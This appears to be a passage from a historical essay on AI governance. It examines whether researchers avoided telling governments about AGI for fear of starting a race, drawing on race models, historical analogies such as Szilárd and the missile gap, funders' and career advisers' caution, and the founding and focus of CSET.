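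In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues vary how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance improves a team's chance of winning. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), explains the mechanism for two competitors. When they learn each other's capabilities, both are tempted to cut corners if they are close together, but they compete less if they are far apart. If the race is highly decisive, the first effect is stronger and knowledge is dangerous, as Armstrong and colleagues found. As luck matters more, cutting corners does less to improve a team's chance of winning, so competitors who know where they stand invest more in safety unless they are nearly level, while those who don't know keep taking risks. Public knowledge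 is therefore often safer when the race is moderately decisive.

"Decisive" here describes how reliably the leading team wins, not how much power the winner gets. Someone can believe that the first country to build AGI will dominate all others and still accept that progress is too unpredictable for a small lead to decide who builds it first. Progress was arguably that unpredictable in the 2010s. Armstrong and colleagues themselves remarked that developers knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was to build or which approach was most likely to succeed.

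The finding strengthens the case for talking to governments that are already competing, since they cannot compare their progress on AGI without discussing it. It does not directly answer the worry about drawing in governments that have not started, and there another result from the draft gives some support to silence. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, so a team with no hope of winning does no harm. Emery and colleagues think this is unrealistic, because a losing team's AI could be dangerous too. When they let part of the risk come from the loser, the total risk rises, partly because teams that are behind tend to take fewer precautions and partly because each team relies on the other's precautions. Under that assumption, a state that entered late and never came close to winning could still make the world less safe.

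### Tomasik's readers

When Tomasik's essay appeared on LessWrong, readers debated whether governments should hear the argument. The essay passed on a friend's warning against publicity, and one reader asked, with some disbelief, whether Tomasik had really just published an idea while leaving open whether anyone should discuss it publicly. Another replied that a post on LessWrong was different from a concerted effort to publicise the idea in government circles.

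Tomasik answered that he had first held two private conversations about whether to post, and that the general consensus had been in favour. The benefit of discussing the topic more widely "among ourselves" seemed to outweigh the possible harm. He was less sure about informing governments. He thought it was not obviously bad, since it might prevent a private free-for-all, but he wanted "careful consensus on a decision like that before moving ahead." Elsewhere in the discussion he leaned towards wanting governments to understand, because it generally seemed better when they understood catastrophic risks, but he still wanted more debate before anyone acted.

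This was close to what the literature on the unilateralist's curse recommends, and Tomasik applied it to himself before he posted. But he did not say who would have to agree before someone approached a government, or how anyone would know they had agreed. If speaking requires consensus and silence does not, a group that never decides will stay silent, even if most of its members lean towards speaking, as Tomasik did.

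His readers had other reservations, which mixed fear of a race with fear of looking foolish. One observed that nobody can warn of the dangers of AI "without bragging of their power", which makes it hard to tell an official about extinction without also telling them about dominance. Another doubted that governments would accept the lie detection that Shulman had suggested for verifying agreements, "even when the future of the galaxy is at stake." A third complained that it was hard enough to get people to take AI seriously as a risk without "wild apocalyptic fantasies" like the scenarios in Miller's book, in one of which an American president orders a nuclear attack on China to stop its AI programme.

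In 2017 another LessWrong user argued that AGI would seem laughable to the public as long as people associated it with the *Terminator* films. If people came to believe that AGI would let its first builder take over the world, the user reasoned, a race would start sooner, so perhaps the community should try to keep the subject out of the mainstream. The user was unsure about this argument, and noted that publicity could also attract talent and government money to safety research. The replies were mostly sceptical. One person asked how anyone knew that greater awareness among political leaders would lead to a race rather than cooperation. Another doubted that the community could affect mainstream opinion at all. The most sympathetic suggestion was to make sure that AGI researchers understood the risks without trying to educate everyone else.

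These were forum comments, many from people with no prospect of meeting a minister, so they are weak evidence of how researchers with access to government behaved. They do show that the argument was familiar by 2013 and even people who took it seriously mostly treated it as unresolved.

### Openness and the language of a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) considered the related question of how much AI developers should share. He concluded that openness about source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could make competition closer around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer might then be unable to win if it used any safety method that slowed it down or limited performance. He thought openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was plausibly good, whether the aim was to benefit people alive today or to give future generations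 equal weight.

Bostrom was writing about what developers release to the world, so his conclusions apply only partly to a conversation with an official. Explaining to a government why AGI matters reveals no source code, but it could reveal something about what developers can do, which he thought might be harmful, and about what they intend, which he thought beneficial. In the 2017 journal version of his paper, Bostrom included among the policy implications that outsiders should be able to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. A government could provide that supervision, but it could also become a competitor.

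His acknowledgements thank Shulman for help with the manuscript and the founders of DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for their comments. So by 2016 the people running a leading AI company were taking part in the discussion of how races start, and any reluctance to share these ideas with governments did not extend to the companies that might race.

Soon afterwards, political leaders began to talk about AI in similar terms. In 2017 Russian President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, who had written about AI races with Stephen Cave in 2018, opened a presentation on the subject with Putin's remark and a Chinese government statement about building a "first-mover advantage" in AI. In *AGI: Racing and cooperating*, he distinguished the many races already under way, for talent, business and military uses, from a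 possible race to AGI. "Beliefs matter," he noted. AGI was still speculative, but at some point it might seem imminent, and competitors might then think there was room for only one winner.

Ó hÉigeartaigh put rhetoric first on his list of things people could work on immediately. He asked whether there were alternatives to the "arms race" framing and how people should talk about an AGI race at all, so he was assuming that they would talk about it. His ideal was a safe, globally cooperative project that everyone could trust to share its benefits worldwide, and no one could create one without involving governments. The concern had shifted since Tomasik's essay from whether to mention a race to how to mention one without encouraging it. That was a sensible response to Putin's remark, although Putin spoke of AI in general, and a researcher could still have thought that officials did not understand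 what AGI would mean.

### Szilárd, Ellsberg and mistaken races

The physicist Leo Szilárd faced a similar choice. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) tells his story as a warning to people who work on AI. Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939, fearing that Germany would build a bomb first, he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt to urge an American programme. Roosevelt approved one in October 1941, and at its peak it cost 0.4% of US national income in a year.

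The race the scientists feared was largely imaginary. Hitler decided against an atomic bomb programme in June 1942. His advisers expected it to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading nuclear physicist, also could not guarantee that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious programme during the war. Belfield concludes that the scientists' advocacy mainly brought nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. He speculates that international control might have had a better chance if the weapons had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953.

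The case is good but imperfect evidence that telling a government starts a race. Even a warning signed by Einstein did not produce an immediate sprint. More than two years passed between the letter and Roosevelt's approval, while war spread across Europe. Joseph Rotblat and his colleagues in Britain were also pursuing the idea, so Szilárd's silence might not have kept it from Roosevelt for long. Belfield thinks it reasonable to assume that the United States would not have sprinted if many scientists had not advocated it and volunteered for it. But that claim is about a large group, and any of them might have spoken if Szilárd had not.

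Belfield's other main example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked at RAND, a think tank that advised the US military. According to secret estimates, the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers in a surprise attack. Ellsberg and his colleagues worked up to seventy hours a week to prevent such an attack, and he and another young analyst did not join the pension plan because they did not expect to live to collect it. In 1961 a new estimate showed that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had about forty. Belfield thinks the mistaken fear brought the build-up of these missiles forward by around five years.

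Ellsberg's case supports silence less than Szilárd's does. Experts did press for a build-up. A group of them claimed a missile gap in the Gaither Report of November 1957, which Belfield compares to Szilárd and Einstein's letter. But the US government was already testing such missiles, and its own secret estimates had alarmed Ellsberg and his colleagues. Secrecy then helped the false belief in a gap persist. The US Army and Navy doubted the gap, but others sidelined them, and the government classified the 1961 estimate above Top Secret. Similarly, when Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project in 1944, officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from telling his colleagues that there was no German programme to deter. Belfield advises experts to make sure that they are in a race and to be wary of demands for secrecy. Researchers need good information about rivals to follow that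 advice, and they are poorly placed to get it if they avoid governments.

Several readers of Belfield's essay objected that he was judging with hindsight. In 1939 the alternative to an American bomb might have been a Nazi one, and one commenter thought the scientists had been right to act given what they knew. Belfield agreed that they were "arguably right, ex ante". Another reader complained that he had concentrated on cases where people overestimated their rivals. The essay also mentions an underestimate, in which American analysts expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build a bomb that it tested in 1949. Belfield replied that he had meant to give people an example to remember when someone told them they were in a race, not to show which mistake was more common.

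Belfield worried that AI safety researchers, who had been concerned about races for longer than almost anyone, might become convinced that China was about to reach AGI and urge the United States to race to build it first. An American project that took the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would cost about $84 billion a year. Szilárd had kept his idea secret for six years because he feared what others would do with it, and he went to the government when he came to believe that they already had it.

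## Caution in grants and career advice

The arguments about races appeared mostly in reports, essays and forum threads. Between 2015 and 2019, a few institutions also had to decide in practice how openly to discuss advanced AI. Open Philanthropy chose which researchers to fund, FHI was building a team to work on AI strategy, and 80,000 Hours told newcomers which jobs to aim for. People at all three published some of their reasoning and urged caution, though mostly for reasons other than fear of a race.

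### A funder's worry about publicity

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, announced that it would make AI risk a major priority. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He also warned that people in this field could easily do harm while trying to do good.

Karnofsky worried that efforts to publicize AI risk could lead to inaccurate media coverage, which he believed had already happened to some extent, and that this coverage could lead governments to regulate too early. He thought regulation at that point would probably slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He also wanted leading AI researchers to take charge of the safety work, but researchers who opposed such regulation might become hostile to any discussion of the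 risks.

A funder could start this process by accident. Karnofsky worried that if Open Philanthropy paid people to think and talk about the misuse of AI, they would have an incentive to attract as much attention to it as possible.

Of the four reasons for keeping quiet, this caution mainly reflects the fear of premature regulation, with some concern for the field's standing among AI researchers. Karnofsky mentions racing only as a cause of accidents, and does not suggest that publicity could start a race. He also came close to making the power claim on a public website, where he wrote that transformative AI could be an enormously powerful tool for authoritarians and that the potential damage was "nearly limitless".

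He was still interested in having Open Philanthropy fund institutions that could publish credible analysis of whether and when governments should intervene, even if they simply argued against intervention for the foreseeable future. He thought AI risk had already received so much attention that premature regulation was a real danger whatever Open Philanthropy did.

Open Philanthropy also asked AI researchers it did not already know well for feedback on its plans, and tried especially hard to find sceptics. It requested 35 conversations and had 25. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than expected, which suggests the danger of a hostile reaction was smaller than he had feared. But a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, so the sample probably made the field look friendlier than it was.

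A year later, Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI, wrote much more about races in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017). He discussed what he called strategic risks, which arise from how governments, companies and other influential actors respond to the prospect of transformative AI. He saw a strong chance that as these actors began to notice what was coming, there could be arms races or even pre-emptive conflict.

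The case for silence rests on the same premise, but Dewey drew a different conclusion from it. He wanted to train full-time strategists who would work out plans in advance, so that nobody had to make them up "in a panic at the last minute". He said Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build such a field, but in the meantime was "interacting a lot with government groups", as well as with think tanks and companies. He also thought it worth asking whether driverless trucks or autonomous weapons would soon provoke a dramatic government reaction. If governments were likely to notice AI for such reasons, silence would achieve little and having advice ready would be more useful.

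### Waiting for the strategy to become clear

Many people who wanted to work on AI policy in 2017 were told there was not yet much for them to do. Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) gave the fullest explanation. Flynn managed FHI's AI strategy programme and had been its main recruiter for over a year, but he was writing in a personal capacity. Karnofsky and others commented on his drafts, without necessarily endorsing them.

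Flynn thought good policy depends on large questions about how AI will develop, such as whether one project or several will end up with advanced AI, how arms races can be prevented, and how open research should be. He thought these questions were too tangled for ordinary research methods, so someone first had to break them into questions that other people could study. He called this disentanglement research. Very few people were good at it. Flynn gave Bostrom as a model and said he had tried it himself and failed. Most work on designing and promoting policies would have to wait until somebody made progress.

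Flynn did not think people should guess in the meantime, because early steps are hard to reverse. It is difficult to get a law passed that is the opposite of one you recently lobbied for, and it is "much easier to start an arms race than to stop it." He could not say whether governments should set up national AI laboratories, loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, or hold developers strictly liable for accidents. He had heard thoughtful people tentatively argue that drawing wide attention to the problems of AI might be bad and that weaker cyber security might be good.

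He therefore advised most people to build their skills and take influential positions, especially in the US federal government. Once the strategy was clear, there might be only a short time to act, so it would help to have many capable people already in place.

This is mainly the argument that researchers had nothing specific to ask for. The people who answered Zach Freitas-Groff's questions that August had made the same argument, but Flynn added that asking for the wrong thing could do lasting damage. The view was common elsewhere. In the comments on CarolineJ's LessWrong post *Global online debate on the governance of AI*, Kaj Sotala, who has written on AI risk, said that nobody yet had any idea how the alignment problem should inform policy.

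Flynn reported "a wide consensus in the community" against acting or proposing concrete policy prematurely. A month earlier, Freitas-Groff had described a predominant view that outreach to elites should wait. Together, these accounts are good evidence that a norm of some kind existed by 2017, though they describe it slightly differently. Flynn's version covered action and policy proposals, so someone could have followed it and still explained to an official why AGI mattered.

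Flynn also made exceptions. He thought researchers could already recommend that governments fund safety research, commit to developing AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested that governments run joint research projects in neutral countries. He cannot have thought the whole subject was off limits, because it would be hard to advise a government against an arms race without telling it what the race might be about.

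The post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", with no explanation. Flynn may have changed his mind about waiting, about how rare the necessary talent was, or about something else in the post, so the label does not show that he came to see the caution as a mistake.

### Advice to newcomers

80,000 Hours had published similar advice three months earlier by Miles Brundage, another FHI researcher. In *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Brundage recommended research over advocacy for the time being because there were few good proposals to promote. He expected that putting long-term AI policy into practice would not become especially important for years.

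Brundage also warned readers that they could do harm by mistake. They might make an arms race more likely by promoting the idea that AI gives a country a strategic advantage over its rivals "without sufficiently discussing the importance of cooperation", or discredit the field with poor analysis or sensational claims. He advised them to be cautious and to talk to experts in detail first.

The first of these warnings is the most direct statement from any of these institutions that talking about the power of AI could start a race. But it is advice about how to present the subject, and it assumes that officials who hear about cooperation as well as advantage will be less inclined to race. That assumption is open to doubt, since James Miller had argued that rival states might badly want an agreement and still be unable to reach one.

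Brundage's suggested employers included those whose officials were most likely to think in terms of rivalry, such as the US National Security Council, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and the Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition for the Pentagon. He thought the field had too few experts in national security. He also recommended working on near-term issues such as driverless cars to gain experience and credibility. A newcomer who took that advice could deal with officials for years with no reason to bring up AGI.

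80,000 Hours has edited the guide since 2017, so the current wording may differ from the original. The organisation's podcast is further evidence that it was willing to discuss races in public at the time. Wiblin (2017) introduced the first episode, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, by asking whether leading militaries would use AI for strategic advantage and whether an international treaty was needed to prevent an arms race.

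80,000 Hours' general advice on avoiding harm is more restrictive. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* describes AI policy as possibly the riskiest field the organisation recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and the work involves coordinating groups with conflicting interests. One of its examples is an attention hazard, in which someone publicises a technology's use as a weapon so that policymakers will respond. The article discusses the late-2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so at least part of it is too recent to show what newcomers heard in the 2010s.

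It also proposes that people considering a risky project consult others in their field, and drop the project if "a significant minority" still thinks it would do significant harm. Bostrom and colleagues had suggested a majority vote as one remedy for the unilateralist's curse, and the two rules can give very different results. Suppose that ten people each have an independent 20% chance of misjudging a project. If the project is good and three objections are enough to stop it, the group will wrongly abandon it about 32% of the time. If six objections are needed, that happens less than 1% of the time. But the stricter rule lets almost no harmful projects through, compared with about 3% under majority rule.

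The stricter rule makes sense if a harmful project would do far more damage than a good one would do good. That could be true of telling governments about AGI, but it was disputed. Under this rule, three worried colleagues out of ten could have stopped a researcher from briefing a ministry, even if the other seven thought the briefing would prevent a disaster.

However, 80,000 Hours did not want people to stay out of government. *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* urged a significant number of people to prepare for work on US policy relevant to the long-term effects of AI. The organisation had already discussed such careers with three senior US officials, three other federal employees and three congressional staffers.

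### Strategy papers that stayed private

Much of the thinking about strategy was not in these public texts. In a 2019 LessWrong discussion, one participant asked who was working on global coordination over AI and later reported that, according to a source, there was a fair amount of private discussion. The source said that this discussion often took a long time to turn into a book or paper, and that people held some of it back because they worried about information hazards and the unilateralist's curse.

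This is direct, though second-hand, evidence that those concepts affected what people in the field published, but it does not show which hazards they had in mind. They might have worried about giving governments a reason to race, or equally about helping AI developers or embarrassing a company. Some of the delay also came from the usual slowness of academic writing.

The participant then got access to a sample of the documents and found them worrying. They all seemed to be based on the assumption that developers could make AGI both safe and competitive with a reasonable investment in safety. If that were true, the main problem for governance would be to stop a "race to the bottom" on safety. But technical safety researchers were discussing the possibility that no feasible investment would be enough, in which case the world would at some point need to limit, slow or stop the development or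 use of advanced AI.

The sample was small, though the participant thought it was at least somewhat representative. One person replied that it matched their impression of governance researchers who were not closely involved in technical work. Technical researchers also disagreed with one another. Dewey had found in 2017 that some AI researchers expected the alignment problem to be solved along the way, some thought work on it was urgent, and most were in between.

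If the report is accurate, secrecy kept technical researchers from correcting an assumption in documents they had not seen, a drawback that defenders of secrecy may not have considered. The disagreement affected what researchers would eventually ask governments to do. Officials would have learned from the view in the documents that developers needed to avoid cutting corners, and from the more pessimistic technical view that governments might need the power to halt AI development.

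The participant proposed a private forum where people could discuss such doubts more frankly. Others thought the mismatch mattered less. One put the chance of transformative general AI within 20 years at about 10%, and the chance of extreme international cooperation at about 5%. This person was happy for many governance researchers to keep working on less extreme, more likely solutions, partly to build credibility. Another participant thought the worries about information hazards were legitimate but wanted the field to work out quickly how to engage policymakers and the public.

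### How much of the record concerns races

The public texts give the four reasons for caution very different weight:

| Source | Fear of a race | Premature or clumsy regulation | Nothing specific to ask for | Fear of looking foolish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Only as a cause of accidents | Main reason | No | Partly, because AI researchers might turn hostile |
| Dewey | A major danger, but not a reason for silence | No | Yes | No |
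| Flynn | A minor reason | Partly, because laws are hard to reverse | Main reason | No |
| Brundage | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 80,000 Hours on accidental harm | No | No | No | Yes |

Only Brundage explicitly warns that describing AI as a source of strategic advantage could encourage a race. Flynn remarks that races are easier to start than to stop, which is a reason not to act early, but he does not say whether acting early means lobbying for a policy or simply telling officials about AGI.

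Races were nevertheless a common research topic. Brundage's guide begins its account of AI policy with the question of how to avoid a dangerous arms race, and the private documents apparently described a race to the bottom on safety as the central problem. In a February 2022 talk, *How could AI governance go wrong*, a CSER researcher said that people in AI governance had discussed racing quite a lot but had paid less attention to the danger of a single company or state becoming dominant.

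The difference probably arose because these institutions feared a race but were more often held back by doubts about regulation, their own ignorance and their credibility. Fear of starting a race may instead have been the main reason for caution, and people may have kept it out of their public writing to avoid giving governments the idea. But Dewey and Brundage both openly described how a race might begin, and neither seems to have thought the subject too dangerous for a conference talk or a careers website. Private documents could still show that this fear mattered more.

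### Letting others set the terms

The most substantial objection to waiting came from a commenter on Flynn's post who claimed an inside view of policymaking. The commenter doubted that the strategic questions would ever have clear enough answers to justify the delay, and expected people with less interest in careful reasoning or human welfare to promote their own policies and gain influence in the meantime. In the commenter's view, if AI strategists did nothing, the result would be "less considered policy" rather than no policy.

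Governments were already taking an interest in AI. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier. Policymakers in Washington had paid little attention to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player, but they had noticed Putin's remark about AI and world power. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had started an AI programme and was hiring. The commenter thought that whoever introduced policymakers to AI would strongly influence how they saw it, so it would probably be very valuable for them to hear about safety before military advantage.

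Another commenter doubted that strategists could work out what to do from first principles. The commenter wrote that if ten clever effective altruists tried to theorise about the medical establishment, someone with years of experience in it could refute them within minutes. AI strategy likewise depended on how governments and companies worked, the commenter argued, so researchers should spend the waiting time dealing with those institutions. This undercuts the argument that researchers should stay quiet because they have nothing to ask for, since talking to officials may be the best way to find out what to ask.

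Flynn does not seem to have replied to either comment, but his post contains a partial answer. He and the first commenter both assumed that early choices are hard to reverse, but Flynn feared that his own side would lock in a mistake, while the commenter feared that somebody else would. Getting in first is useful only if one's own guess is likely to be better than other people's, and Flynn was unsure whether several obvious policies would help or do harm. 80,000 Hours had learned that a poor first impression is hard to correct. In its early days it promoted taking a well-paid job in order to donate to charity, and years later many people still thought this was its main recommendation, despite several corrections.

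That answer works fairly well for specific laws. A researcher who does not know whether strict liability would make AI safer should not lobby for it just because someone else might lobby against it. The answer works less well for introducing officials to AGI. Researchers could explain that a race could be dangerous for everyone without taking a position on liability, and Flynn himself was ready to tell governments to avoid a race.

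His advice to take government positions partly answered the objection, since people already in office could respond if policy began to change. But it did not settle what they should say about AGI while they waited. The commenter, who did not call for immediate action either, agreed that irresponsible recommendations could do harm, but proposed questioning the consensus and deciding how much uncertainty was acceptable before speaking. Open Philanthropy became more active in Washington in 2019, when it funded a new think tank on security and technology.

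## A security think tank that left AGI out

The think tank was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded it $55 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Two further grants of $8 million and $38.9 million in 2021 brought the total to about $102 million. The founding director, Jason Matheny, had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services.

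A donor that took AGI seriously was now paying people to brief national security officials about AI, less than two years after Carrick Flynn had reported a wide consensus against acting prematurely. Flynn went to work at CSET, as did Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst who had spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI. Matheny said in Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny* (2019) that the first team also included people from OpenAI and DeepMind. But Open Philanthropy described seven of his colleagues when it announced the grant, and only Toner had a background in AI safety. The others included a CIA specialist on Chinese science, a former Pentagon official who had worked on cyber policy, and a former chief judge of the military appeals court.

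### Talent, chips, China and data

CSET planned to compare countries' strength in AI by tracking investment, publications, data and hardware. It would also study how trade and workforce policy affect the movement of talent and knowledge, and how AI might change other strategic technologies. As part of that last topic, it would examine how rival nations could avoid accidents and miscalculation.

Matheny told Georgetown University that people should worry less about how powerful AI systems were than about how easily they broke, and that an undergraduate could fool most of them. He said they were more likely to lead to "digital Flubber" than to Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. The Skynet comparison was as close as he came to AGI in the interview. Open Philanthropy files the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but its account of the grant does not mention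 AGI or human extinction.

Toner described the early work in more detail in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours. She had just testified to a commission that advises Congress on the risks of economic ties with China. Her main message was that the United States could not keep AI inside its borders the way it might keep a rocket. Researchers published almost everything, and restrictions would mostly drive the best of them abroad. She liked to test sentences about AI by replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" and seeing whether they still made sense.

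She thought America's great advantage was that people wanted to move there. Her testimony included a chart of patent holders' migration, which showed a net gain of about 190,000 for the United States and a net loss of about 50,000 for China. CSET was therefore preparing detailed proposals on visas and green cards. It had also urged NIST, the federal standards institute, to build a national test bed for AI and develop technical standards for safety and reliability.

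CSET did discuss safety with officials, but it meant the safety of systems that malfunction. Wiblin asked Toner whether anyone at CSET or in Washington thought about more ambitious machine learning systems, which would learn general reasoning and act in new situations as humans do. Toner replied that she did not consider them in her day job, though they were interesting to read about at weekends. She said the idea was "not really something that's in our wheelhouse," because Washington had "a healthy skepticism" about it and CSET wanted to help with decisions that were coming up soon.

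Her favourite analogy was also hard to reconcile with the power claim. She compared AI to electricity, which changed almost everything armies did without being a single weapon, and she found it a little strange to ask who would "get" either one first. An official who accepted the comparison would see no endpoint for countries to race towards.

### Possible reasons for the omission

Evidence from the time best supports the explanation that officials were not asking about AGI. Matheny said CSET had chosen AI because policymakers' demand for analysis had grown much faster than the supply. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that conversations with officials shaped many of CSET's topics, and that officials mostly wanted to know about competition with China. She also allowed that AI might fade from relevance, as she thought blockchain had, and said CSET would then move on to something else.

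This explanation is partly circular. Officials rarely ask about a subject that nobody has brought to them, and Toner herself said they had no time to think through different options. Lack of demand can explain why a think tank would neglect AGI, but not why a donor worried about AGI would fund that think tank.

Open Philanthropy's published reasons suggest an answer. It expected governments to act on AI more often as research progressed, and wanted them to have good advice when they did. It also wanted CSET to prepare people for important policy jobs, much as Flynn and Miles Brundage had recommended in 2017. CSET could do both without mentioning AGI. Matheny himself later oversaw policy on technology and national security in the Biden White House.

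Credibility probably mattered too, though none of the people involved gave it as the reason. Toner came close in a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, when she recalled scepticism in Washington. People were surprised that emerging technology and national security could occupy a whole organisation: "Like, four people?" If that subject seemed too narrow, a centre devoted to AGI would have had an even harder time.

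CSET's staff may also have found nearer-term questions more interesting. Toner told ChinaTalk that she came from the AI safety community but that most of her colleagues were not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change everything. She also said CSET focused on nearer-term questions because it relies on data, and until recently there had been a huge gap between the systems anyone could test and the hypothetical ones people worried about. Now that the gap had narrowed, CSET was hiring someone to work on the most advanced AI.

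Toner was by then CSET's interim head and had an interest in presenting its choices as based on evidence. But her account fits what she said in 2019, and she still doubted the idea of a race in 2025, when she said in 80,000 Hours' *The Geopolitics of AGI* that it was not at all clear that AI had a finish line. It would have one if the first system able to improve itself decided everything. If she had compared AI to electricity only to keep officials from racing, she would have had little reason to keep doubting the race once companies were openly telling governments about AGI.

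No one in these statements and interviews gives fear of a race as the reason for leaving AGI out. Open Philanthropy did mention arms races when it announced the grant, but as a reason for talking to officials. It agreed with Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that national security officials often cared too much about technological superiority. It thought pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more likely, and that better advice might help.

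Open Philanthropy did worry about attention, as it had in 2016. It thought CSET might prompt premature regulation by drawing attention to AI and security, but trusted it to "communicate carefully". This is the closest the record comes to an expectation of discretion, and it concerns regulation.

Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk and spent years arguing that competition with China mattered, later recalled people asking whether saying so would "accelerate the race". He does not name them, and they were worried about discussing China, not AGI. CSET's founders probably did not share that worry, since they made China one of their main subjects. CSET therefore seems most likely to have left AGI out because of a lack of demand and sincere doubts about AGI, with credibility as a contributing reason, though private correspondence could change that assessment.

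### The national security commission

Matheny also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021) reports that the commissioners approved their final report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021. They urged the government to spend billions of dollars on AI. The Washington Times (2021) quoted their central claim, that "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China".

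NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* says at the start that AI is not a single breakthrough like a stealth bomber, and that the "race for AI supremacy" is unlike the race to the moon. It treats even electricity as too narrow a comparison. The opening chapters of NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*, from January 2021, are about threats, defence, warfare, autonomous weapons, intelligence, technical talent and confidence in AI systems, and none has AGI in its title.

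The commissioners agreed with Toner that AI was a broad technology with many uses, but drew a much more competitive conclusion. She considered talk of an AI arms race premature and criticized the idea in the Future of Life Institute's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*.

The commissioners called for victory over China because of AI's more ordinary military and economic uses, whereas advocates of silence had assumed that states would start racing if someone told them AGI could be decisive. Keeping quiet about AGI could not prevent the commissioners' call, but it might still have kept officials from turning a broad competition into a race for AGI.

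### Accusations of hidden influence

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of the people Open Philanthropy was funding in Washington. It focused mainly on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. Three of them worked for the senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Others worked in the Pentagon, the State Department, congressional committees and think tanks, including CSET.

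The critics complained that this network talked too much about catastrophe. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Congress would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought a licensing system for advanced AI would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in the company.

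Other critics objected to concealment. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where they came from. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the investigation for *Fortune*, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". In a later Politico article, which VentureBeat quoted, an anonymous biosecurity researcher called funders linked to effective altruism "an epic infiltration".

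Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the organisation had no active role in selecting, training or placing the fellows, and that many of the groups it funded did not share its concerns about catastrophe. He called the suggestion of a financial motive misguided. Moskovitz said any returns from Anthropic would go to philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran Horizon, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. Tessa Baker, speaking for CSET, said it had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms.

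The evidence on screening is mixed. Open Philanthropy said in a document last updated in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that applicants need not hold any particular worldview. The best evidence of secrecy concerns RAND, which Matheny was by then running. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher there, emailed several people a detailed proposal for licensing AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not final. Whatever the reason, Alstott was keeping the proposal from the public while sharing it with congressional staff, the reverse of what cautious researchers had done in the 2010s.

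The charge of a hidden motive is weaker in CSET's case because Open Philanthropy said on its website in 2019 that it was funding CSET to reduce the risks of advanced AI, including accidents and arms races. However, an official who read a CSET paper on visas might not have known this. CSET's independence does not fully answer the charge either, since a donor can influence a debate by choosing which independent researchers to fund. Politico reported that CSET depended on Open Philanthropy for almost all its money, although Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a $3 million grant in 2022 for its work on AI and cybersecurity.

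By then CSET was speaking more openly about AI's long-term risks. Dewey Murdick, who had succeeded Matheny as its director, testified about them alongside Alstott.

### Did the work on chips encourage a race?

Another criticism of CSET is that it may have encouraged the competition its donor feared. It studied how the United States could stay ahead of China in chips but said little about what the most advanced AI might do, so officials could have learned how to compete without learning why they should be careful.

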